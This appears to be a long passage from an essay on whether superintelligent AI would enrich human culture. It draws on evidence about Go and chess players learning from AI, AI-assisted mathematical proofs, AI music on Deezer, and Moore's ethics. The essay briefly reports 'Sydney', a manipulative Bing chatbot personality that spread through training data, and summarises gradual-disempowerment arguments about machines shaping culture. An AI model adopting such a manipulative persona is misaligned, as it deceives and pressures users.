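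If KataGo's choice would win 55% of the time and the player's choice 52%, the player's move scores 97, which is 100 minus the difference of 3 percentage points. To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move at which each game's sequence of moves differed from every earlier game in the database. They subtracted that move's number from 60, so a game that first differed at move 10 scored 50. They looked only at the first 60 moves of each game.

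Quality barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017. Novelty had been falling, as we would expect since each year's games leave fewer sequences untried, but it jumped at about the same time.

New moves also became better. Before AlphaGo, the first move in a game to depart from all earlier recorded games was on average 0.61 points worse than other moves, after the researchers adjusted for the player and the stage of the game. After AlphaGo, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that new moves came to contribute more than familiar ones to better play. New moves did improve more, but they were still about 0.09 points worse than other moves, so players seem to have gone from losing ground by being original to losing almost none.

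Shin and colleagues tested whether players had just memorized the machine's answers by leaving out the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's first choice. The quality of the remaining moves still improved. Quality also rose for moves 21 to 50, by which point almost every game has reached a position nobody has seen before, and for replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's line. They also added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, as if those games had come before AlphaGo, and the rise in novelty hardly changed. This is fairly good evidence that players learned more than a list of answers. It isn't conclusive, because someone who had memorized KataGo's second choice, or another program's first, would look like an independent thinker.

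Choi, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement among 1,242 professionals. They analysed 750,990 moves from 25,033 games played between 2015 and 2019, comparing those made before and after February 2017, when a strong program called Leela became available to everyone. Before then, the average move reduced a player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's choice. Afterwards the loss was about 0.76 points smaller, a fall of roughly 30%. Players made fewer serious errors, and the worst mistake in a typical game lowered their chance of winning by 4 to 7 points less than before. Young players, who were probably the keenest users of the new programs, improved most, which makes it more likely that AI caused the change.

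In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, TuesdayBornWhale (2025), a competitive Go player who trains with AI, interprets the data from Shin and colleagues as showing that AI has had a minimal effect on human performance. But an improvement of 0.76 points per move adds up to about 23 points over thirty moves, which would be a large advantage against an opponent who hadn't improved. A better reason for caution is that Choi and colleagues found the largest gains in the early moves, which players can prepare at home. Their data covers only 30 moves per game, while professional games often last more than 200, so neither study shows how much better people have become at the later stages.

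### The same openings

Many players think AI has made Go less interesting. Michelle Kim described their complaints in a February 2026 article for MIT Technology Review, reprinted in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* (Griffin, 2026). Players used to show their personalities in the first 50 moves, but professionals now memorize much the same openings from AI. Ke Jie said in 2021 that the repetition was tiring and painful to watch. Lee, who had learned Go as an art and retired three years after his defeat, told Kim that copying moves from an answer key is no longer art.

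The top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, spends most of his waking hours before a match studying KataGo's suggestions. A 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League (*baduk* is the Korean name for Go) found that his moves matched AI's 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5% for all players. These percentages are weaker evidence of copying than they seem. In the data from Shin and colleagues, about 40% of all moves since 1950 matched KataGo's first choice, even though there was no strong program to copy for most of that period. That figure covers only the first 60 moves of each game, so it isn't directly comparable, but it shows that good players often choose the same moves as a program they have never studied.

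*The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, drawn from professional Go games played from 2003 to 2021. Over many generations, Go players developed standard sequences for fighting over a corner. The study identified each sequence by the first eight alternating moves in a corner. For about 15 years, the four most popular sequences together made up only 8% to 13% of those played. After Leela's release, the top four's share rose to as much as 37%. The sequence that became most popular had almost never appeared before, but soon accounted for 18.7% of the total.

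They also calculated a concentration index by squaring each sequence's share and adding the results. It rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. Dividing 1 by this index gives Jost's effective number of order 2, so the variety of corner play fell from the equivalent of about 200 equally common sequences to about 20.

The best players converged most. In 2021, ten sequences made up 66.8% of those that the top tenth of professionals began and 52.6% of those that the bottom tenth began. Choi and colleagues suggest that stronger players are better at working out why a program's suggestion is good and how to follow it up. The new sequences also give the two players more equal chances than the old ones did, so players converged partly by dropping ideas that turned out to be mistaken. The old sequences are still in books and databases, but a player who uses one may start the game at a disadvantage.

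### How both can be true

Games became more original even as openings became more alike. Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026) point out in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* that novelty is a property of a single work, measured against what came before, while diversity is a property of a whole collection, so one can rise while the other falls.

Suppose twenty games follow ten well-known openings, two games to each, and every game leaves the record at move 12, for a novelty score of 48. Then a program recommends five opening moves that nobody has played in that order. In the next twenty games everyone plays those five moves, and each game continues with a different sixth move. The first game leaves the record by move 5 and the others at move 6, so every score is at least 54. The scores have risen even though the number of openings has fallen from ten to one.

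Novelty of this kind should fade, because once a few hundred people have copied a new opening, it is part of the record, and players have to go further into a game to do anything new. Data that stops in 2021 could therefore reflect a temporary burst.

Beheim's results in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) suggest that part of the change was temporary. He used 118,348 games that people played against each other between 1600 and 2024, and measured how much the mix of first and second moves differed from one year to the next. The difference jumped in 2018, then returned to its level before AlphaGo. He also mapped 50-move openings by their similarity, and found that those played since 2016 slightly extended areas people had already explored but formed no new cluster.

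Human players changed the opening more in the 1930s than strong programs did later. Young professionals such as Kitani Minoru and Go Seigen abandoned the usual first moves and tried radical alternatives, though nearly all of these had disappeared by the 1990s. The variety of the first two moves reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo, and rose moderately after strong programs arrived, so AI can't be responsible for all the sameness in modern Go. Beheim notes that the earlier decline coincided with a change in who played whom, as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones. This fits Derex and Boyd's finding that fully connected groups explore less.

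The variety of first moves could rise while the variety of corner sequences fell because the first two moves mostly settle where each player will start. Players still choose among several starting points, but they follow far fewer set sequences once a corner fight begins. Beheim's own diagrams show some of this narrowing. Openings in which both players start on the 4-4 points of neighbouring corners branched out widely in the internet years, then lost branches after 2016.

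Ideas from machines can outlast the excitement about them. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which three AI agents joined the first of several generations of human players. The agents used a counterintuitive strategy that only one person in 600 had found alone. The strategy spread to the human players and survived through four later generations that included no AI.

The middle of the game has changed too. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) used KataGo to estimate how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depend on one another during the first 200 moves of professional games from 1980 to 2026. A high score means that one move can affect several fights at once. Scores were fairly steady until 2007, rose from around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before.

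Cerioli and colleagues conclude that players learned from AI not to simplify positions too early. The timing only partly supports this, because the programs of 2008 were much weaker than professionals. A high score isn't a sign of skill either, since beginners score highest. An official quoted in 세계일보's *프로기사 연구 모임 시들… 'AI 스승'에 대국 공부* offers a less flattering explanation. He suggests that people can't follow AI's intricate plans to the end, so they abandon them partway, and a fight in the centre often breaks out at that point. Under either explanation, players still have to think for themselves once the memorized opening ends.

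### Chess

Chess players also prepare their openings with programs. According to Jacobs, masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that both sides know to be equal. Draws have become more common among top players. In the 2018 world championship, Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana drew all twelve classical games over more than 50 hours and settled the title in faster games. Go games almost never end in a draw because the second player receives compensation that includes half a point.

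Some evidence suggests that AI caused part of the convergence. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) found that players on an online chess platform who had received more AI feedback used a less varied set of openings. This could be because ambitious players both analyse more games and specialize more, so the study also compared the variety of openings across the whole platform just before and after changes to the feedback feature. It concluded that AI feedback did reduce that variety. In a survey of chess experts in *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% agreed that heavy reliance on AI had flattened players' styles. All of them said that surprise still mattered in games between people.

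Chess programs choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will reply perfectly, so young grandmasters sometimes pick a slightly worse move that a human opponent won't have prepared for. At the 2024 Candidates Tournament, Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu, then 18, won a game after answering a famous old opening with a move that programs had long rated inferior. Other players had avoided the move because of that rating, which made it more surprising. The commentator Peter Leko, a former challenger for the world title, hadn't seen it in 25 years.

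Superhuman chess itself can be varied. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* compares people's first moves with those favoured by AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. Between 1400 and 1800, nearly everyone advanced the king's pawn, so people's first moves had an entropy of only 0.33 bits, equivalent to about 1.3 equally common moves. By the end of the twentieth century it was 1.87 bits, or about 3.7 moves. AlphaZero started with all 20 legal moves about equally likely and narrowed them down as it learned, but only to 2.86 bits, or about 7 moves, which is still a wider range than the best human players had. AlphaZero's figures come from the probabilities it gives each move before it calculates, averaged over several training runs, so it might play fewer moves in practice.

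### Lessons from AlphaZero

Players learn from a program mostly by looking at its moves and guessing the reasons for them. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; journal version 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to extract the reasons directly. They looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal calculations that distinguished the lines of play it rated best from slightly worse ones. They kept a pattern only if it was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of people's and a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples. Each pattern they kept might be a chess concept that people didn't yet have.

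The researchers then turned the concepts into puzzles for four top grandmasters. The players first tried some positions without help, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions of the same kind, and finally tried new ones. All four did better after studying the solutions. The sample was tiny, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with unusual puzzles. Solving a puzzle is also easier than recognizing during a game that an idea applies. But the study suggests that even the best human players can learn some new ideas from a superhuman program.

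### Two stones against KataGo

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo by two games to one with a two-stone handicap, which gave him extra stones on the board at the start of each game. The Korea Times reports that he began the deciding game with an estimated 99% chance of winning and a lead worth 18.5 points. He won by 11.5 points, so KataGo gained about 7 points on him over the 221 moves. Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating the program consistently even with two stones.

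The result was still impressive, because many experts had thought that winning a single game would be a success, and some analysts had suggested that people might need six handicap stones. The commentator Park Jung-sang said that without ten years of learning from AI, the match wouldn't have been easy even with three stones. Nobody can check this, because Lee played his 2016 match without a handicap and against a weaker program. Lantz explains in *Go Lives* that professionals had played many casual games against KataGo and other recent programs, but never a serious match for substantial prize money.

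Lee has become more hopeful too. In *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026), he compares the gap between himself and Shin Jin-seo to the distance between heaven and earth, and says Go has shown that people improve quickly when they study and understand AI. That improvement doesn't resolve his earlier complaint, since a player can become much stronger by studying an answer key.

### What a closed game can show about culture

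Go and chess are verifiable tasks, like proving a theorem, because the rules determine who has won. AlphaGo Zero started with nothing but the rules of Go, and after three days of playing against itself, it won 100 games out of 100 against the version that had defeated Lee. No rule determines which of two novels is better, so superhuman play is weak evidence that a machine could produce great work in the arts. The recent proofs in mathematics are better evidence of what machines can discover.

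The games are more informative about how people respond to a machine that is better than they are. Professionals adopted good ideas from AI within about two years, including some that contradicted what their teachers had taught them, and they kept playing. They also converged on the same few openings. A similar AI adviser might narrow the arts less, since a composer who ignores the latest fashion doesn't automatically lose to one who follows it. But it could also narrow them more, because chess and Go players have a reason to surprise their opponents, while someone who just wants a decent story has no opponent to surprise.

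Human players are also protected from machine competition in ways that most people aren't. Tournaments forbid them to consult programs during a game, and fans prefer to watch people. Park says games between programs are too complex to follow and too flawless to be exciting. A publisher or a pharmaceutical company has no such reason to exclude machines, so the survival of professional Go is weak evidence that people would go on writing novels or developing drugs for a living. Even with this protection, Lee said his reason for playing had vanished.

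A program that plays Go can't decide that Go should be different. At an event for the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's victory, Shin Jin-seo said that AI looks only for winning answers, but that it also matters to think about why one plays (경향신문, *류동완 4단이 말하는 'AI 시대 한국 바둑의 미래'*). Carlsen, bored with memorized openings, promoted freestyle chess, which shuffles the starting position so that most preparation is useless. Boden would call this change to the rules transformation, and it was people who wanted it. A superintelligence could presumably invent games too, but AlphaGo and Stockfish can't show whether people would want to play them.

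## Whether people would understand the new work and keep making their own

Go professionals could learn from AlphaGo because it played a game they had studied since childhood, but a superintelligence might produce science that nobody could understand. It might also produce so much good art that few people bothered to make their own.

### Interpreters and oracles

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang (2000) imagined the first possibility in a one-page story for *Nature*, written as an editorial in a future scientific journal. In the story, "metahumans", who received brain-altering gene therapy before birth, dominate research. They share their findings by digital neural transfer, which ordinary brains can't receive, and the journal has received no original research for 25 years.

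The remaining human scientists interpret metahuman work. Some decipher cryptic translations of metahuman papers, and others take metahuman devices apart to learn the physics behind them. A few use a portable neutrino detector they don't understand to try to work out what a metahuman particle collider under the Gobi Desert is doing. The editorial argues that this is still science because it adds to human knowledge. Humans may also notice uses that metahumans overlook, such as a therapy that would gradually raise an adult's mind to the metahuman level.

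Chiang's humans fall behind partly because nobody teaches them properly. A superintelligence that people could question might teach them much better, if it was willing to explain its work and they could follow the explanation.

In *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*, Kim Dae-shik, a professor at the South Korean university KAIST, doubts that people could understand a superintelligence's work. He points out that nobody explains a vet's prescription to a dog. He imagines future generations waiting outside data centres as the ancient Greeks waited at Delphi, and taking a medicine recommended on the basis of calculations no human can understand. He worries most that people could no longer judge whether the advice made sense.

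Medicine is one of the easier cases, though. Doctors can test a drug by comparing patients who take it with patients who don't, even if nobody knows how it works. It would be much harder to check the oracle's answer about a decision that a country makes only once, such as whether to adopt a new constitution.

### Deutsch and McGinn

The physicist David Deutsch thinks people can understand anything that anyone can explain. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes his argument from *The Beginning of Infinity*, where he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees suggested that our brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee's brain can't understand quantum theory.

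Deutsch says the claim that people couldn't understand a superintelligence's ideas could mean two things. Our brains might just be too slow or have too little memory, in which case computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. Brains and computers are both universal, so with enough time and memory, either can carry out any computation the other can. Or there might be explanations we couldn't grasp however much speed and memory we added. Deutsch thinks believing this amounts to believing in the supernatural, and that anyone who accepts it might as well have kept believing the Greek myths.

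The philosopher Colin McGinn defends almost the opposite view in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He calls a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if it can't form the concepts needed to understand that theory. Monkeys are presumably closed to the theory of electrons. McGinn argues that people are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness.

One of his arguments is that people couldn't fully grasp a theory of how a bat's brain produces the feeling of echolocation. The theory would have to include a concept of that feeling, which people can't form because they have never experienced it.

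McGinn has a good answer to the charge of supernaturalism, which is that electrons are natural even though monkeys can't conceive of them. Deutsch could reply that monkeys can't explain anything, while people have crossed a threshold beyond which a mind can explain everything. He may be right, but he hasn't shown that people have crossed it. As one participant in the online discussion observes, if there is something no human can think of, we might never notice the gap.

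McGinn's argument is also narrow. It concerns one subject, which is unusual because understanding it may require having had particular experiences. People can understand a new theorem or a better engine without having felt anything in particular.

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) point out that people can have an accurate theory without grasping it intuitively. Mathematicians can prove that a tesseract, a four-dimensional cube, has 16 corners and 24 square faces, but they probably can't picture one. Physicists can make extremely accurate predictions with quantum mechanics and still find it baffling. Boudry and colleagues also complain that pessimists usually consider a single unaided brain, when scientists have instruments, mathematics, computers and one another. If there is a limit, they expect progress to get gradually harder as people approach it rather than stop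 suddenly.

### "In principle"

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch says that the programs our brains can run have no limits "apart from speed and memory capacity", but those are the limits that matter for most practical purposes.

The recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much the limits on human reading matter, and how far people can get around them. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), Levent Alpöge tried to generate a version in ordinary language and got more than 250,000 pages, which he decided not to release. Someone who read ten pages a day would need 68 years to finish it. Within days, other people had posted expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, Root.cz reports. At that pace, the longer one would take less than six months. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, published on 2 December by Olga Holtz of Berkeley,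 sets out the logic of the argument in six pages.

Holtz's version leaves out the computational detail, and the much longer guide described by Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove outright. But readers can still learn much of why the result is true without spending a lifetime on it. In an even more extreme case, mentioned in Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says he has condensed the argument of OpenAI's 49-page proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis into half a page.

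Not every proof will shrink like this. In any consistent system of axioms strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. Otherwise, a computer could calculate from a statement's length a limit on the length of its shortest proof, then settle whether the statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Mathematicians showed in 1936 that no computer can settle this for every statement. People can sometimes shorten a proof by adding an axiom, but then they have to decide whether to believe the axiom.

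Gamburd (2026), in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan*, distinguishes proofs that nobody has read from proofs that nobody could read in a lifetime, and expects AI to produce the second kind before long. He blames training, which rewards a model when proof-checking software accepts its proof, whether or not people can read it. Companies could change this. For example, they could reward a model when people who have read its explanation can solve new problems. Researchers used roughly this test to see whether grandmasters had learned AlphaZero's concepts.

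Another difficulty with Deutsch's remedy is that extra speed and memory might let people do a computation without understanding it. A small child could follow written rules for manipulating symbols and produce a correct piece of advanced logic without any idea what it was for, and we wouldn't normally say that the child understood it. Deutsch himself doesn't equate computation with understanding, and he might answer that the extra hardware should become part of the person's own mind. In that case, the therapy in Chiang's story would solve the problem, but only for people willing to become something like metahumans.

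People also have to want to understand. Patel cited a survey in which a fifth or more of American adults couldn't do tasks such as finding the expiry date on a driving licence, and asked Deutsch whether those people could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said they could if they acquired the necessary background. He compared them to an acquaintance who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want to enough to learn it. If people count as able "in principle" to understand things they will never want enough to learn, Deutsch could be completely right and most people could still understand very little of what a superintelligence discovered.

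Even willing people can study only so much. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) counts 722 manuscripts in OpenAI's October release, grouped into 372 families of results. Suppose it takes one mathematician a year to understand and explain a family, and 200 mathematicians do nothing else. They would understand half of the new families if machines produced 400 a year, but only one in 2,000 if machines produced 400,000. People would still learn 200 new families a year in both cases, and in the second they would have far more to choose from.

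### Using, understanding and building on

Doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full account of how it works, and they still use lithium without one. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) gives these examples to show that people can benefit from an artifact they don't understand. For a sick person, the benefit may be all that matters.

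Understanding an artifact adds something even when people can already check that it works. Liu reports that in August three researchers working with Claude announced new Hadamard matrices, which are square grids of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. The best known of these has 668 rows. A computer can check all 222,778 pairs of rows in moments, but the check doesn't explain where the pattern comes from. Another group then analysed the structure of the matrices to find out.

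People usually need to know which part of an idea makes it work before they can build on it. In his note on the Riemann proof, Alpöge calls the argument a descendant of one that Stepanov used for a related problem about functions. Stepanov's method depends on multiplicity, roughly the number of times a function reaches zero at the same point, and whole numbers have nothing obviously like it. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute for multiplicity, which someone who knew only that Stepanov's theorem was true would have had no reason to look for.

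People can also build with things they don't understand, as Chiang's scientists do with their neutrino detector. But they wouldn't be able to repair it if it broke, or make one that measured something slightly different.

Heidari and Mohseni say that science needs a community that can explain results, challenge them and keep the skills to do both. They would let people use a treatment that had passed its trials, but record it as verified and not yet understood. They answer the objection that everyone already relies on experts by saying that, with a human expert, at least one person understands.

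Another objection is that explaining old results takes time away from finding new ones, and they admit that it does. This should matter less with a superintelligence, because once machines find new results faster than any person could, a scientist who spends a year explaining one delays very little. Liu even holds that people who understand an AI-assisted proof and help others understand it contribute more to human understanding than those who used AI to find it.

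### Income, audiences and apprenticeships

People who could understand all the new work might still stop making their own. A film studio that can get a good score for almost nothing will probably hire fewer composers. Listeners' time is limited, so the hours they spend on machine-made music leave fewer for music made by people. Young composers may suffer most, because the simple jobs they would have learned from are the easiest to hand to a machine.

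The loss of apprenticeships could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose a country has 1,000 composers who each work for 40 years, so that 25 retire and 25 start every year. If only half as many start each year, the country still has 875 composers after ten years. It takes 40 years for the number to fall to 500, and by then it may be hard to find enough teachers to reverse the decline. The damage can also start before machines can do the work well. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) points out that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in a skill once they expect machines to take it over.

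People also create for reasons other than pay. As a student, Alpöge secretly planned to tackle the Riemann hypothesis decades later, and tried to learn every tool he might need. He wrote that solving it meant losing "a principal guiding light". Hindustan Times reports that the mathematicians Frank Calegari and Jacob Tsimerman agree that mathematics is no longer a good way to seek personal glory, but that people who want to understand it have plenty ahead of them. This is encouraging, but universities have mostly hired mathematicians to prove theorems. People who aren't paid for such work need a lot of free time to do it, and an orchestra would find that harder to manage than a poet.

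### A culture that doesn't need people

Kulveit and colleagues think more than jobs is at stake. They treat songs, recipes, beliefs and customs as variants that compete to spread, as genes do. Until now all of these have needed human hosts, so useful customs tended to spread with the people they helped, while very harmful ones tended to die out with the communities they ruined. This gave people some protection without anyone having to intend it.

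AI can create, select and pass on culture, so in future a cultural variant could spread because it suited machines. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes manipulative personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this text entered the training data of later models. Models from other companies can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

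In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, human culture flourishes but becomes marginal. They compare this to Indigenous cultures in North America, some of which have more elaborate art and wider reach than ever but little influence over the states around them. In their extreme scenario, machines make culture mostly for one another and people can't understand it.

The weakest step in this argument is from machines making culture to machines choosing it. As long as people decide what to read and listen to, a song still has to please somebody. But people already leave many of these choices to recommendation algorithms, and a personal assistant that picked someone's news, music and friends would choose far more. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios and notes that they assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose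 influence. People might well rebel early in the process.

The culture as a whole might drift away from what people want even if the machines were good at art and each did exactly what its owner asked. Most other worries about AI and art depend on the machines being bad at it.

### Carrying out ideas

Others expect AI to release human creativity. Lehrer (2026), in *AI Won't Replace Human Creativity. It Will Unleash It*, argues that people have usually had ideas but lacked the means to carry them out. The Romans knew the basic principles of steam power but didn't have the materials or the economic incentive to build useful engines. Leonardo da Vinci sketched flying machines that nobody could build. An inventor patented a digital music player in 1979, decades before storage and batteries were good enough. If AI lets one person do what used to take a team and a lot of money, many more ideas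 should become real.

This is plausible for films, games and software, where the work is mostly on a computer and the cost of a crew stops most people from trying. It is less convincing as history. A chatbot that explained steam engines perfectly would not have given the Romans better metal. Lehrer also mentions that suitcases with wheels and retractable handles are less than 50 years old. Suitcases and wheels had both existed long before that, so it looks more like nobody had thought of the idea, or nobody wanted it.

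His main historical example is Çatalhöyük, a settlement in what is now Turkey where thousands of people lived more than 7,000 years ago without streets or doors. He suggests that many such things had not been invented yet. He also suggests that someone may have imagined a street but lacked the means to make one. The archaeological evidence doesn't show which explanation is right.

Lehrer expects people to keep the job of choosing among the possibilities, because AI lacks judgment and taste. Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* similarly predicts that judgment about which results matter will become the scarce resource in mathematics. But a superintelligence would by definition have better judgment than people in virtually every field. The only part of Lehrer's argument that would still apply is that people might want to carry out their own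 ideas, even if a machine had better ones.

### Ninety thousand tracks a day

The streaming service Deezer has some of the best evidence on what happens when machine work becomes nearly free. In August 2025 it received almost 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day (Michigan Public, 2025). Clubic's *Marre de la musique générée par IA ?* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the figure was nearly 90,000, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, but that AI tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams. Up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning someone faked the listening to collect royalties. If the same share held in 2026, genuine listening to AI tracks would be as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

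Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes AI music's low share of listening to the company keeping these tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so the low share isn't good evidence that people don't want AI music. AI tracks can reach many listeners on services without such a rule. The Straits Times' *Deezer to launch AI music filter* reports that 57% of the people who switched to Deezer in October already had at least one AI track in their library, while 74% of streaming users in a survey believed they had none. One track in a library of thousands is weak evidence, but it suggests that people accept AI music when they don't know what it is.

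People often can't tell AI songs from human ones. In a survey Deezer commissioned in October 2025, 97% of 9,000 adults in eight countries failed a test with two AI songs and one human song. That is worse than chance, since someone who guessed at random whether each song was human would get all three right one time in eight. Perhaps the AI songs sounded more human than the real one, or many people gave no answer.

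In the same survey, 80% wanted labels on fully AI-generated music, 52% thought it didn't belong in the main charts, and 69% thought it should earn less than human music (Deezer, 2025). Engadget's *Deezer will let listeners completely filter out AI music* (2026) says that nearly half of streaming users would like it gone from their feeds. Many people, then, say they care who made a song even when they can't hear the difference. We should discount this somewhat, since Deezer sells its detection software and so benefits if people want labels.

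Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, told Reuters that people who like an AI song replay it like any other but become much less attached to the artist. If he is right, AI competes well as background music but struggles to win the kind of fan who buys concert tickets. In 2025, Deezer's researchers checked whether the flood of AI tracks reflected a new musical scene or a new generation's taste. They found neither, and much of it was essentially spam.

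The evidence on earnings is thin. Deezer cites a forecast by CISAC, an international body of authors' and composers' societies, that AI will put nearly 25% of creators' revenues at risk by 2028, which could mean up to €4 billion. Not all of the revenue at risk will necessarily be lost, and CISAC has an interest in a high estimate because it represents creators. Deezer says the effect on artists' royalties on its own service is minimal because it removes fraudulent streams before paying anyone. Royalties on Deezer aren't evidence about the earnings of musicians who make advertising jingles or film scores, whose customers may care much less about who wrote the music.

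### What may not last

A superintelligence could write songs that people loved, and perhaps start a genre, instead of filling streaming services with spam. The lack of a new musical scene in 2025 is therefore a poor guide to what it would do. AI music's low share of streams could also change quickly. Deezer's detector looks for traces that today's music generators leave in the sound, and the company says it misses about 2 in every 1,000 AI tracks. At 90,000 AI tracks a day, it already misses around 180. A superintelligence trying to pass its songs off as human could presumably leave no traces, and AI labels would then depend on the honesty of whoever uploaded the music.

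The preference for human authorship might last longer, because it doesn't depend on machines being worse. If a fan values a song because her favourite singer wrote it about his own divorce, a machine's song can't offer the same thing, however good it is. But the preference could fade among people who grow up with AI artists, and a survey of today's adults can't show whether it will.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) predicts that human mathematics will flourish even when AI is arbitrarily more powerful, because people will still want to understand. It adds that any AI has limited computing power, so there will always be directions that no machine has explored. This is probably true, since mathematics is endless. But a superintelligence would presumably explore the most promising directions first and leave people what it considered not worth the effort, like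 the crumbs in the title of Chiang's story *Catching crumbs from the table*. Some of what it left might still be very good, because a machine following its own interests could easily miss something that people would love.

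## Whether new ideas and artifacts make a civilization better

Even if a superintelligence produced a lot of varied new work, and people could understand much of it and kept making their own, we would still have to ask whether their civilization was better for it.

### An old vaccine

Measles still kills roughly 100,000 people a year, most of them young children, although doctors have had a good vaccine since the 1960s. Suppose a superintelligence did nothing but get that vaccine to every child, by planning deliveries, keeping the doses cold and answering worried parents' questions, and measles disappeared. The world would be much better, with almost no new ideas or artifacts. The "only if" claim is therefore false as a claim about welfare.

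The delivery plan may itself be a new idea, but almost any accomplishment includes something new in this sense, so counting it would mean the claim no longer excludes anything. The plan is also good because it protects children, not because it is new. If one machine ended measles by organizing clinics brilliantly and another did it by hiring enough nurses, the children would be equally safe. The brilliant method might work for polio too, but that would matter because it would protect more children.

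Saving a child from measles is an improvement even if the child never creates anything. So it is also no defence to say that some of the children who survive will grow up to write songs and prove theorems, though no doubt they will. Ending measles would be worthwhile even if the stock of ideas shrank as a result, for instance because researchers dropped a dozen promising projects when the disease was gone.

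A superintelligence could enrich human culture without adding new ideas or artifacts, because cultural richness also depends on what people can take part in. So the claim that it must add them is too strong even when limited to culture, where it looks more plausible. A machine that taught every adult to read would make culture richer, even if it wrote nothing itself. A machine could also keep a dying tradition alive. Lederman's *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* describes the dialects of Val Camonica, a valley in the Italian Alps. They have different words for boiled chestnuts, dried chestnuts, and dried chestnuts that have been seasoned and boiled. Young people there no longer speak these dialects. If an AI tutor got a few hundred young people to start speaking them, the valley's culture would be richer without any new words.

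Teaching and preserving can only pass on what people have already made, so a culture that did nothing else would eventually stop growing. How much new work adds depends on whether old work can do the same job. A new medicine may treat a disease that nothing treated before, but a new novel competes with all the good old novels a reader hasn't read yet. At a book a week, a million books would last her more than 19,000 years. If the new novel is worth 90 to her and the next one on her list is worth 88, she gains only 2 from the new one's existence. She might gain much more if it dealt with something no old novel could, such as growing up alongside a superintelligence.

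### New tortures and a vault of paintings

Adding to the stock of ideas and artifacts isn't enough to make a civilization better either. A machine that invented a hundred new methods of torture would add a hundred ideas that secret police could learn from and build on. We could exclude such cases by counting only valuable novelties, as Boden's definition of creativity does. But then adding to the stock would make a civilization better in some respect almost by definition, and we would still need to know which new things are valuable.

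Suppose a machine paints a thousand masterpieces and seals them in a vault. If nobody can ever open it, the paintings aren't part of a stock that people can draw on, just as the good novels in the library of every possible book aren't. The case is harder to judge if everyone has a key but nobody looks inside, because the stock has grown but nobody's life is different.

### Moore's two worlds

The British philosophers Henry Sidgwick and G. E. Moore disagreed about almost exactly this question. Moore quotes Sidgwick at length in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Sidgwick thought nobody would consider it rational to try to produce beauty in nature that no human being could possibly contemplate. He accepted that an artist might devote himself to making beautiful things without thinking about who would see them, and that someone might care more about the growth of knowledge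 than about who had it. But on reflection, he thought we should pursue beauty and knowledge only as far as they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human existence.

Moore asked his readers to imagine two worlds. One is as beautiful as they can make it, with mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars in perfect proportion. The other is a heap of filth. No human being has ever seen either world or ever could. Moore thought it was still better for the beautiful world to exist, and that if we could do nothing more valuable, we would have a duty to produce it. If he was right about this one case, some things are good apart from their effect on anyone, and Sidgwick's principle is false.

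We can't carry out the experiment properly, because we have to picture the two worlds to compare them, and most of us would rather picture mountains than filth. That preference is about our own experience, which the example is supposed to leave out.

Moore soon conceded most of the point, and even he would have seen very little value in filling the vault. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of the same book, he agreed with Sidgwick that the value of unseen beauty is "so small as to be negligible" beside the value of being conscious of beauty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* adds that his later book *Ethics* implicitly denied that beauty has any value by itself.

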